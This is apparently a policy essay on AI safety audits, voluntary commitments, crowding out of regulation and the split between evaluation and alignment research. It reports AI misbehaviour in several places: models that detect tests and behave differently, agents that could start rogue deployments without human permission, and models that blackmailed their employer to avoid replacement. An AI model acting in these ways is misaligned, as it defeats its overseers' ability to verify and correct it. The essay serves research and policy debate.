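A developer's own tests can greatly understate what its model can do. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes cyber tests on which Meta got poor results from its own model. Other researchers repeated them with better tools and methods, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous cyber abilities, but the company's tests could not support that conclusion. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts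 and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman admits to picking bad examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Good test results are also weak evidence of how a model will behave once people start using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the "evaluation gap". In one medical setting it describes, researchers looked at more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Testers also cannot anticipate every way a system might fail before its release. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) tested three frontier models with additions meant to help users verify answers. The same addition brought one model to the top score and made no difference to another. Tests of a model alone, or of another company's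 product, therefore don't establish how a finished product will behave.

Tests of what a model will try to do are also weakened by the ability of some models to tell when they are being tested. This can change their behaviour, and according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), models that mention the test often behave more safely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites one study in which models that remarked on a test behaved much as they did otherwise, though it still calls this awareness the blind spot of any behavioural test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 4.6 often said it was under evaluation, so Apollo decided that its results could not provide reliable evidence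 of the model's alignment.

In the Bayes example, a model that behaves well only when it detects a test raises the pass rate of unsafe developers, possibly to that of safe ones. If the two rates were equal, passing would be no evidence of safety. The developer of such a model may have done nothing dishonest and may be as mistaken about its safety as everyone else.

### Whether published tests support the companies' claims

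Several outsiders have compared what developers conclude about their models with the evidence they publish. Stein-Perlman reviewed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reports on models from 2025 and found that most did not explain why the results meant the models were safe. OpenAI published results from four biology tests of o3, which did well on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed o3 below its "high risk" threshold and did not say what score would have put it above.

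Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined AI companies' tests for biological risk. Benchmarks of automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch could clearly interpret the published results of only these benchmarks, because the companies gave too little information about their other tests to work out what a score meant. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of developers' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, also recommends more openness.

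Evaluators with access to confidential material have gone further. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging its users or developers. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. But it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognised them. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is not available before a release, or for a model that a company uses only internally.

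Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that none of its models up to Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied heavily on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said that Anthropic's evidence alone would probably have led it to disagree. Only readers of the full review would know that Anthropic had passed without a sound argument of its own.

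A company can also pass by changing the standard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but saying a model is "below the threshold" no longer means what it did before. The article adds that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register improvements in its models because the models already score so high.

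These reviews provide good evidence that tests cover too little and that an unsafe model could pass some of them. The reviews don't measure how lawmakers or the public interpret a pass, so the evidence that people overestimate what a pass shows is weaker.

### Whether a promise misleads people more

Supporters of checkable terms can reply that an uncheckable promise would mislead people more than an incomplete audit would. A company that doesn't intend to stop can promise not to build anything uncontrollable as easily as a sincere company can. In the table above, the promise justifies only one point more confidence. People who trust a false promise are unlikely to discover their mistake until something goes wrong.

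The harm from false assurance depends on how many people believe it and how firmly. Mistaking the easy check for the strict one produces 29 points of false assurance. To mislead someone as badly, the promise would have to convince them that the developer was about 80% likely to be safe. People who distrust AI companies are unlikely to become that confident on the companies' word alone, but they might trust an auditor. In 1990, Hogg defended his confidence by citing the inspection procedures, not Iraq's treaty promise. One minister's answer doesn't prove much, but a promise alone would not have supported his reasoning, and Westover worries about the same kind of reasoning in safety cases.

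Checks do better over time because they can contradict what a party says about itself. North Korea accepted inspections in 1992 under the same kind of agreement as Iraq's. It declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single round of processing. Rosenthal and colleagues describe how the agency, by then alert to gaps, took samples that indicated several rounds. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold radioactive waste. North Korea refused to let inspectors see them, and the Security Council failed to make it comply. Still, the checks stopped other governments from accepting the declaration as true.

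METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a similar example from AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make these deployments hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. The public would not have learned this from a promise to keep models under control. However, the warning did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July.

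The reply is therefore right about audits that can produce bad news and let the auditor publish it. It is much weaker for a check that nearly every developer passes, because observers learn little more from such a check than from a promise, even though the check looks more trustworthy.

### Stating what an audit covers

The easiest remedy is for auditors to say what they did not examine, so that readers don't mistake a partial check for a finding of safety. The IAEA (2026) now does this explicitly. Its director general told the board in June that the agency had been unable to verify 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and could not tell whether Iran had suspended enrichment.

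METR is similarly frank about its pilot with the four companies, though it put the details in a footnote. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR disclosed a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. The four could not veto the report, an improvement on earlier arrangements, but METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". By contrast, *Audit Cards* (2025) finds that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access, and proposes a standard format that would include them.

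Auditors can also grade their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including its security, how its managers make decisions, and models it uses only internally. At the fourth, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. In terms of the Bayes example, each higher level should make an unsafe developer less likely to pass. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1 and recommend level 2 soon for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so no AI audit can currently rule out that a determined company has fooled the auditors.

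Under the proposal, each audit finding would also come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and would lapse automatically when they no longer hold. Companies change their models and the software around them so often that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Nuclear inspectors already grade their conclusions. Where an Additional Protocol is in force, the IAEA can look for undeclared material as well as check what a state has declared. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement. For another 61, it drew that conclusion only about declared material. Under a similar system, Iraq in the 1980s could have received at most the lower grade. But grades don't rise quickly by themselves. In June, an EU (2026) statement still listed 75 states with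 the higher grade and 63 others with unfinished evaluations.

Labels help only people who read them, and they don't make the underlying check harder to pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want rules to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that don't leave them dependent on the company they audit, because that dependence would weaken AI audits as it does factory inspections. Finally, they propose a body to oversee the auditors.

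Wider access addresses the mistake that inspectors made at Tuwaitha. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to examine a company's training process as well as its finished products, and to report incidents. An evaluator who can go wherever an employee can is much more likely to come across a project that the company left off its list.

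## Do weak agreements make stronger ones less likely?

An audit that misled nobody could still do harm by crowding out a stronger measure. Suppose Congress is considering a limit on the compute that AI companies use to build more capable models. The companies agree to publish audited accounts of their compute, and Congress decides to wait a year to see how the accounts work. The accounts are accurate and everyone knows that they restrict nothing, yet the limit has become less likely. Supporters of modest terms expect the opposite effect, called crowding in, where the accounts would make the limit easier to pass.

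### How a weak measure could block a strong one

People who hear that companies are dealing with a problem may stop worrying about it and pressing for a law. Some critics feared a similar loss of public concern after the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Legislators also have reasons to defer to a voluntary scheme, since it costs the government nothing and lets them say that something is being done. Negotiators have limited time, so a year spent settling the format of a compute report leaves them less time to agree on a limit.

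Companies may also block a law on purpose. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that restrain themselves to keep consumers from seeking regulation. Campaigning takes time and money, so consumers will do it only if a law would give them a good deal more than the companies already offer.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Measure restraint from 0 to 100, and let each point be worth one unit to the public. A campaign would win a law that requires 80 points, and would cost the public 30 units. If companies do nothing, the campaign leaves the public 50 units better off, so people campaign. If companies voluntarily adopt s points, the law adds only 80 − s, and the campaign is worth its cost only when

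80 − s > 30.

Companies can therefore prevent the law by adopting 50 points, and they escape the other 30.

The public loses nothing in this example, because it gets 50 units without a campaign and would have got 80 − 30 = 50 with one. A stronger threat also forces companies to do more. If a campaign cost only 10 units, they would have to adopt 70 points to prevent the law, and if it cost more than 80, they could safely do nothing. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this effect in data on toxic chemicals. Companies released less as membership in conservation groups, a stand-in for the threat of regulation, increased. This measure is indirect, since members may also put pressure on companies in other ways.

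But the public does lose if it misjudges what companies are doing. If people believe that companies have adopted 50 points when they have adopted only 20, they won't campaign, and they end up 30 units worse off than if they had. Companies may also slip back once the campaigners have moved on. If reviving a campaign costs 40 units instead of 30, companies can drop to 40 points before a new campaign is worthwhile. Audits protect the public from both problems if they measure the restraint that matters, but audits that measure something else can make the public misjudge companies even more.

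Weak agreements can also delay stronger rules. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models activists, companies and regulators together, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A delay of a few years might be acceptable in exchange for cheaper regulation of packaging or timber, but it would be much more harmful for AI if the people who expect dangerous systems within a year or two are right.

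### How a weak measure could help a strong one

Lawmakers can copy a working rule more easily than they can invent one. This was a large part of the original case for responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a developer ties its safeguards to the capabilities of its models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 when METR was still called ARC Evals, predicts that effective rules will take much trial and error. Someone has to work out which tests to run, how often to run them and which safeguards each dangerous ability requires. Companies could start on this immediately, and regulators could later borrow their methods and hire their staff.

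Companies that have accepted a burdensome rule also gain a reason to want it imposed on their rivals. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in 2023 that governments are good at handling an industry in which 80% of companies have committed to a standard and the other 20% are charging ahead, because the solution is obvious. These are reasons to expect a weak rule to spread, but not necessarily to get stronger. A stricter law would also burden the companies that already follow the weak rule, so they may use their influence to keep the law from requiring more than they already do.

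New institutions are more likely to want stricter terms. Inspectors learn where the gaps are, and their organisation usually gains staff and authority if it can close them, as the IAEA did after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered in 1991. An auditor that depends on the companies for income has less reason to ask for powers they would dislike.

Hubinger also disputed the idea that a weak agreement uses up a fixed stock of influence. He argued that American presidents who get one bill through Congress tend to find the next one easier, because people want to work with a winner. If the same holds for AI, a negotiating team that has settled the format of a compute report will have more authority when it negotiates limits. The comparison is loose, since a president's next bill, unlike a stronger AI agreement, need not require more of the people who accepted the last one.

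### What the experiments found

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies can head off stricter laws by adopting modest rules of their own. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental regulation. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

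The results for officials and activists are the most useful, because a survey of the public alone can't show whether the people who write laws, or campaign for them full time, would be harder to satisfy. Both groups moved in the same direction as everyone else.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein studied a similar effect in six experiments published in 2019, using two government policies instead of a law and a company scheme. The stronger policy was a carbon tax, which cuts emissions but raises prices. The weaker one was a "nudge", a measure that steers people without forcing them. Electricity companies would sign households up to renewable energy by default, but households could opt out.

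In the first experiment, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. Half could only accept or reject a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. The others could adopt the tax, a nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second. Later experiments varied the description of the tax, the type of nudge and the order of the questions.

| Comparison | People | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
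|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with the same description of the tax | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat stressing the cost of the tax | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costly tax with the green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costly tax with an unrelated pension nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Tax question first or nudge question first | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| The same, among graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |

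The pension nudge, which enrolled workers in a savings plan by default, had no effect on support for the tax. This helps to rule out the explanation that people merely dislike adopting two policies at once, because then any nudge would have reduced support. But when people considered the pension nudge first, support for a stronger pension policy, expanding Social Security (the American state pension), fell from 59% to 41%. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

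The drop was about as large among public policy graduates as among the general public, even though more than half of the graduates in the whole sample said they had held jobs that influenced policy. The size of the effect varied, and in the two repeats of the first experiment it was about 8 points, small enough that chance could explain either result on its own.

The last experiment tested ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. It was 72% when the researchers explained that the nudge would make only a small difference to total emissions, and 73% when they explained instead that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Neither explanation noticeably reduced support for the nudge. People could apparently support a small measure and a large one together once they understood how little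 the small one would do, or once the large one seemed less expensive.

### How far the results apply to AI

The carbon tax experiments are good evidence that crowding out happens in people's judgements, but much weaker evidence about legislation. Participants made a hypothetical choice in a survey that took about five minutes, with no exposure to lobbyists, hearings or news. An 18-point fall in survey support does not mean that a real tax becomes 18 points less likely to pass.

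The motive to settle for a weaker measure may also be smaller for AI. A carbon tax costs ordinary people money, so they have reason to hope a cheaper measure will be enough. A limit on AI training would not directly cost most people money. The motive would be stronger for legislators who fear losing to China or whose states depend on the AI industry, because a compute report would let them act on AI risk without limiting training.

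Two findings suggest that a checkable AI agreement could reduce support for law. Malhotra and colleagues found that a scheme reduces demand for law most when the whole industry joins, and an AI pact needs to include every leading company. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) studied Swiss attitudes to rules on companies' human rights and environmental conduct, and found that only credible initiatives substantially reduced support for regulation. An audited AI agreement would therefore probably reduce support for law more than a vague promise would.

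That isn't necessarily a mistake by the public, because a credible scheme leaves less for a law to do, as in the 50-point example above. The danger is a scheme that is credible only about something narrow, such as one that accounts for developers' compute without limiting it.

A scandal may not revive that interest quickly. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) concluded from an experiment with 2,112 people that short-run shifts in public support for regulation are unlikely to keep companies in check. Accepting a weak scheme in the hope that its first failure will produce a strong law is therefore a considerable risk.

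Crowding out also matters only to the extent that the stronger measure had a chance. Suppose a strict law would remove 50% of some danger and a weak agreement would remove 5%, with no extra benefit from having both. If the law has a 20% chance of passing on its own, it removes 10% of the danger on average. Let p be its chance of passing once the weak agreement exists. The agreement is worth having if

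50p + 5(1 − p) ≥ 10,

which means that p must be at least about 11%. The agreement can cut the law's chances almost in half and still break even. If the law had less than a 10% chance to begin with, the agreement would be worth having even if it destroyed that chance completely. On the other hand, if the weak agreement removes no danger at all, any reduction in the law's chances is a loss.

### The argument over responsible scaling policies in 2023

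AI safety researchers had this argument in the autumn of 2023, shortly after METR set out the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) and Anthropic adopted the first one. Some campaigners were calling for an immediate pause in developing more capable models. Under an RSP, a company would continue development but say in advance which abilities would be too dangerous for its existing safeguards. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would need security strong enough to prevent the model's theft, and reliable barriers to misuse before releasing it. If it couldn't provide that security, it would have to stop developing further models of that kind until it could.

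Hardly anyone in the argument thought such policies were enough. METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In October, after some readers worried that METR was offering RSPs in place of law, it added that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation "now or in the future". The dispute was mainly about whether an inadequate policy would make an adequate one easier or harder to get.

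Siméon Campos, who worked on European and international AI standards, thought responsible scaling policies (RSPs) would make stronger rules harder to achieve. Other dangerous industries first decide how much risk is acceptable and then show that they are below that level. American nuclear regulators, for example, require a reactor design to have no more than a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage a year. Anthropic's policy called certain failures "unlikely" without giving a number, and Campos pointed out that this could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. RSPs also lacked a systematic way to look for dangers that nobody had thought of. Campos expected lawmakers to miss these differences and accept the weaker approach because it seemed to offer safety without sacrificing capabilities.

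Campos objected to the name "responsible scaling" for the same reason, since it implies that scaling will continue whatever the tests find. He proposed "voluntary safety commitments" instead, with a notice at the top of each policy that it was not a recommendation for law and a link to measures that would be sufficient. The carbon tax experiments support this remedy, since telling people how little the nudge would achieve removed the crowding out. They also suggest that the notice would not have greatly reduced support for RSPs.

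Paul Christiano, who contributed much of the thinking behind RSPs, agreed that the name might give a false sense of security. But he expected the policies to help regulation by showing the public what companies were doing, giving critics something specific to criticize, and establishing that serious precautions could be necessary. He said he would otherwise have had significant reservations about them. He had mostly seen people propose RSPs when the most likely alternative was less action. In the calculation above, this implies that a strict law was already unlikely, so RSPs could not reduce its chances by much.

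Christiano also thought very good RSPs could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, though he later explained that this assumed international regulation as well. Campos feared that companies would adopt policies far weaker than the ones supporters described, and would still get credit for the strong version because supporters could always point to it when defending the general idea.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, liked responsible scaling policies (RSPs) because people could support them without agreeing about the danger. He would have preferred a worldwide pause, but doubted that a broad coalition would form around one. People who thought the danger was distant or exaggerated might still accept a pause that began only if tests found dangerous abilities. Once they agreed that some conditions would justify stopping, they could argue about which ones. He also feared that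 a pause that was badly enforced, or covered only some countries, might do more harm than good.

Karnofsky acknowledged that governments might treat RSPs as sufficient, but he thought the risk was fairly low. He argued that legislators would treat the industry's policies as a minimum if the public strongly supported tougher rules, and that getting conditional pauses into industry standards would be a large gain if it didn't. This argument assumes that RSPs don't affect public support, but the experiments indicate that a voluntary scheme can reduce it. In some countries, companies' adoption of RSPs could therefore weaken the public support that would have led legislators to go further.

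Hubinger went furthest, calling good RSPs basically necessary as a first step. In his scenario, companies would promise to stop at certain capabilities, governments would turn those promises into law, and researchers would learn to examine a model's inner workings well enough to tell whether it was safe. By the time a model might be capable of taking over, the law would require this examination, and companies that couldn't pass would have to stop and work on the problem. He presented this as one way things could go well, not as a forecast. He also thought companies would give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, which was a reason to write the strictest conditions early.

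The sharpest disagreement about stopping was over an exception METR had suggested. A company could continue despite its own limits if it believed that its rivals' continued progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including intense lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. METR did not want only the careful companies to stop. Campos called this a "white knight clause" and said it made the commitment meaningless, because every company considers itself one of the good ones. He suggested that a company instead promise to follow adequate safety measures if all its large competitors accepted them too, with reliable enforcement. The company would then be offering to stop racing rather than reserving the right to race, though the promise would bind nobody until the others agreed.

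Campos and Hubinger also disagreed about whether a weak framework could be strengthened in time. Campos asked for an example of any industry that had greatly strengthened a weak safety framework within five years. Aviation had done so over decades, in response to repeated crashes. Hubinger replied that AI's growing economic importance would keep creating opportunities to pass new laws, and that Campos's conclusion depended on expecting dangerous AI to arrive before anyone could use those opportunities.

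Several participants had a stake in the outcome, and most disclosed it. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Hubinger worked for Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP. Campos's preferred alternative was the kind of risk management standard he was working on. These interests are a good reason to judge the participants' arguments by what happened next, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

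| Question | What supporters expected or hoped for | What Campos expected |
|---|---|---|
| Will companies adopt strong policies? | METR: more than one company will have a reasonably strong first version within a few months | Companies will not adopt ambitious policies unless governments intervene |
| Will the policies improve? | METR: outside criticism and practice will produce strong, tested versions at more than one company | There is no good evidence that this can happen within a few years |
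| Will they help regulation? | Christiano: effective regulation will become more likely. Hubinger: governments will make the policies compulsory and stricter | Companies will promote a weak version and lawmakers will probably accept it |
| Will companies stop at their limits? | Hubinger: companies that cannot show a dangerous model is safe will have to stop | The exception for dangerous rivals will let them continue |
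| Will there be time to correct mistakes? | Hubinger: new chances to legislate will come in quick succession | Serious risks will arrive before regulation can catch up |

The adoption and stopping predictions are the easiest to judge, because companies publish their policies and any changes to them. The prediction about regulation is much harder to judge, because nobody can observe the laws that would have passed without RSPs. The disclosure laws in California and New York could be the first stage of Hubinger's plan or the weak substitute that Campos feared. A better test is whether later laws set limits that the companies had not already chosen.

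## Do checkable terms draw effort away from alignment research?

Auditors can count a company's evaluations but can't measure its progress on alignment, so if a lot depends on passing the audit, managers may move people from alignment research to evaluations. The company would then look more careful while doing less about the main danger, even if nobody lost interest in stronger rules.

### Why rewarding one task can harm another

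Economists call this the multitask problem. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that a fixed wage can be best even when employers can measure part of the work well and workers respond strongly to bonuses, because most jobs also include tasks that employers can't measure. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages, when the usual theory implied that those who could measure output well should pay large bonuses. In that theory, bonuses make people work harder but expose them to risk, since luck affects results.

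Suppose a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation and can measure how fast the work goes but not how careful it is. The builder will gladly work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the hours are divided between speed and care, so the builder divides them as the owner asks. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, each hour moved from careful work to fast work earns the builder extra money, so all the hours move. The builder may even work 50 hours, because the bonus makes longer days worthwhile. But a house built without any care is worthless, so the owner would pay more for a worse result and does best to offer no bonus for speed.

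In less extreme cases, where the builder takes some pride in careful work or the two tasks don't compete for the same hours, a small bonus can be worth paying. In general, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for the tasks that compete with it.

For an AI company, evaluations correspond to speed and alignment research to care. Arms control had a similar problem when limits on missile launchers shifted competition to warheads. How strongly an agreement draws effort towards evaluations depends on its terms. A ranking of companies by test results always rewards more work on tests, whereas a fixed list of tests rewards it only until the company has finished the list. A modest list should therefore distort a company's research less than a ranking would.

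Holmstrom and Milgrom also described two ways to protect the unmeasured task. An employer can assign it to other people, whose pay doesn't depend on the measured task. An AI company could do this by keeping separate budgets for its evaluation and alignment teams, or by leaving the required tests to outsiders. The employer can also make competing activities less rewarding. A cap on capabilities research would protect alignment research this way, because a company would give up less by moving researchers and chips to other work if it could no longer use them to build stronger models.

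### Leaving a checkable term open

Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that when one part of a bargain is impossible to verify, the parties often do best to leave other terms vague, even terms they could check. The vague terms let each side respond to conduct that it can see but could not prove in court.

Suppose a company can do serious alignment work for $20 million or token work at no cost. A regulator with staff inside the company can tell the difference but couldn't prove it to a judge. If the law fixes the review of each new model at 60 days, the company gains nothing from the serious work. If the law allows anything from 30 to 90 days, the regulator can finish in 30 days when the work is serious and take 90 when it isn't. If each day of delay costs the company $1 million, doing token work would save it $20 million but add $60 million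 in delay costs. A fixed review length is easy to check, but it would remove the regulator's only means of rewarding serious alignment work.

Vague terms work only if the people who interpret them use their discretion well. The AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish companies it dislikes, whereas a limit on compute would apply to all frontier companies equally. Rivals who expect each other to cheat would also keep arguing about what a vague term meant. Vague terms therefore suit a trusted domestic regulator much better than an agreement between the United States and China.

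### When a testing rule helps

To see when a testing rule would do harm, suppose the value of a company's safety work is the square root of the product of two numbers, the people working on evaluations and the people working on alignment. Both groups are then necessary, because the company needs evaluations to find problems and alignment research to fix them.

| Situation | People on evaluations | People on alignment | Safety value |
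|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rule requires 80 on evaluations, no new staff | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Same rule, 12 new staff for alignment | 80 | 32 | 51 |
| Same rule, 30 new staff for alignment | 80 | 50 | 63 |
| Company that had neglected evaluations | 20 | 80 | 40 |

If the company meets the rule by moving 30 people out of alignment, the value falls from 50 to 40. One more alignment researcher would then add about four times as much as one more evaluator. Hiring 12 alignment researchers would make up the loss, and replacing all 30 would raise the value to about 63. The effect therefore depends mainly on whether the total number of staff grows.

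The effect also depends on where the company started. A company with 20 people on evaluations and 80 on alignment would gain from a rule requiring 50 on each, even with no new staff. The formula also gives the two tasks equal weight. If alignment counted three times as heavily (an exponent of three quarters for alignment and one quarter for evaluations, instead of a half each), moving 30 people from alignment to evaluations would cut the value from 50 to 28, and hiring replacements for them would raise it to only 56.

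If a company hires its 30 alignment researchers from universities and nonprofits where they already worked on alignment, it increases its own staff without increasing the number of people in the field. Hiring them from teams that build more capable models would increase that number and also slow those teams.

### How companies divide their safety work

Applying the example requires knowing how many people work on evaluations and how many on alignment, and how those numbers changed once companies began to promise tests. The existing figures are too coarse for this. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares companies by how much safety research they publish. A reader commented that it seemed to miss posts that Anthropic puts only on its alignment blog, which would make Anthropic's alignment work look scarcer than it is. Even a complete count of published research would leave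 out work that companies keep private.

Compute is no easier to sort into evaluations and alignment. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. The estimate covers one week, relies on best-effort labels, and does not separate evaluations from alignment. Audited compute reports might not separate them either. Larsen and Dean's sample report puts all research other than capabilities research in one category. Splitting that category would help, but compute figures would still undercount theoretical work, which needs people more than chips.

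The line between evaluation and alignment research is blurred. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on tests of Claude Opus 4.6, lists a "comprehensive alignment assessment" among the safety evaluations. The researchers who designed it could count as evaluators or as alignment researchers.

Companies' written commitments lean towards work that outsiders can check. METR's summary in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluations, information security, safeguards on released models and accountability, but not alignment research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, calls for internal monitoring, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee. Gan points out that the accord doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety research.

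These documents show where the pressure is, but not that anyone changed jobs because of it. The data cannot show whether evaluations have already drawn people away from alignment. The multitask argument gives a good reason to expect some loss of alignment research wherever staff are scarce and the audit has serious consequences, but it doesn't predict how large that loss would be.

### Scores that rise with capability

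A measure can also misdirect research by rewarding the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capabilities score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability and training compute. A company could raise its "safety" score on such a benchmark just by building a more powerful model.

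Scores for alignment, truthfulness and resistance to fixed sets of adversarial inputs rose strongly with capability. Scores for bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model were only weakly related to it. More capable models did worse on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on the risk of helping to make weapons. If a 2024 agreement had set targets for safety scores, they would have worked best in those last two areas, where developers could not meet them just by training a bigger model.

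*Safetywashing* concludes that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research and that empirical measurement should replace it. The paper recommends improving bad measures, so it doesn't support critics who oppose measurement itself.

The correlations describe the models and benchmarks of 2024, and both have changed a great deal since. By February 2026 Anthropic was reporting harder tests of its safeguards, tests of honesty and of safety when a model acts as an agent, and investigations of the model's alignment. The main worry now, raised by Cotra and Apollo Research, is that models may game a benchmark or recognise a test. A required score would reward a company whose model did either. An agreement would be safer if it required companies to run the tests and publish the results, rather than to reach a certain score.

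### What evaluations contribute to alignment

Evaluations can make alignment research more productive, even if the two compete for the same hours, as the multitask argument assumes. In Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment, for example, researchers put models to work in simulated companies and found that some would blackmail or betray their employer to reach a goal or avoid replacement. *Teaching Claude why* later described how Anthropic had reduced the problem. Without the tests, the researchers would have had less idea what to fix and no way to tell whether the fix had worked.

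This reply is strongest for faults that current models already show. A good deal of alignment research concerns systems that don't exist yet, and researchers can't determine by testing a current model whether a method will work on a far more capable one. The AI Futures Project concedes that its preferred regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk, would reward companies for keeping near-term risk low but might not reward long-run safety research enough. A company might reasonably respond by spending more on monitoring its current models and less on questions that will matter in two years.

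### Fixing the amount of safety research

An agreement could instead guarantee resources for safety research and let the researchers decide what to study. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to alignment in 2023, and in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The current proposals differ mainly in how an auditor would verify that the research was about safety.

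The AI Futures Project would avoid the question by requiring publication. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on "transparent" safety research, or donate it to outside nonprofits, and publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that used this compute to improve its models would bear the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit. The share would start at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies wasted it, and rise to perhaps 25% once the rule seemed to work. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of research they had to publish, which would make that research less useful.

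Larsen and Dean would cap capabilities research without setting a minimum for safety research. In their hypothetical example, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, other research rises from 4% to 11%, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers. Without a safety minimum, auditors only have to decide what counts as capabilities research, and companies gain nothing by labeling product work as safety research. Larsen and Dean think thorough auditing could keep errors to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be tolerable for checking a 15% cap but larger than an entire 5% safety minimum.

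A third proposal comes from ptd, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026), ptd asks companies to promise 25% of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and the AI Futures Project expects AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210. The 25% figure comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes to safety. ptd calls this first step "obviously, not enough" but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent.

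### What a larger share would buy

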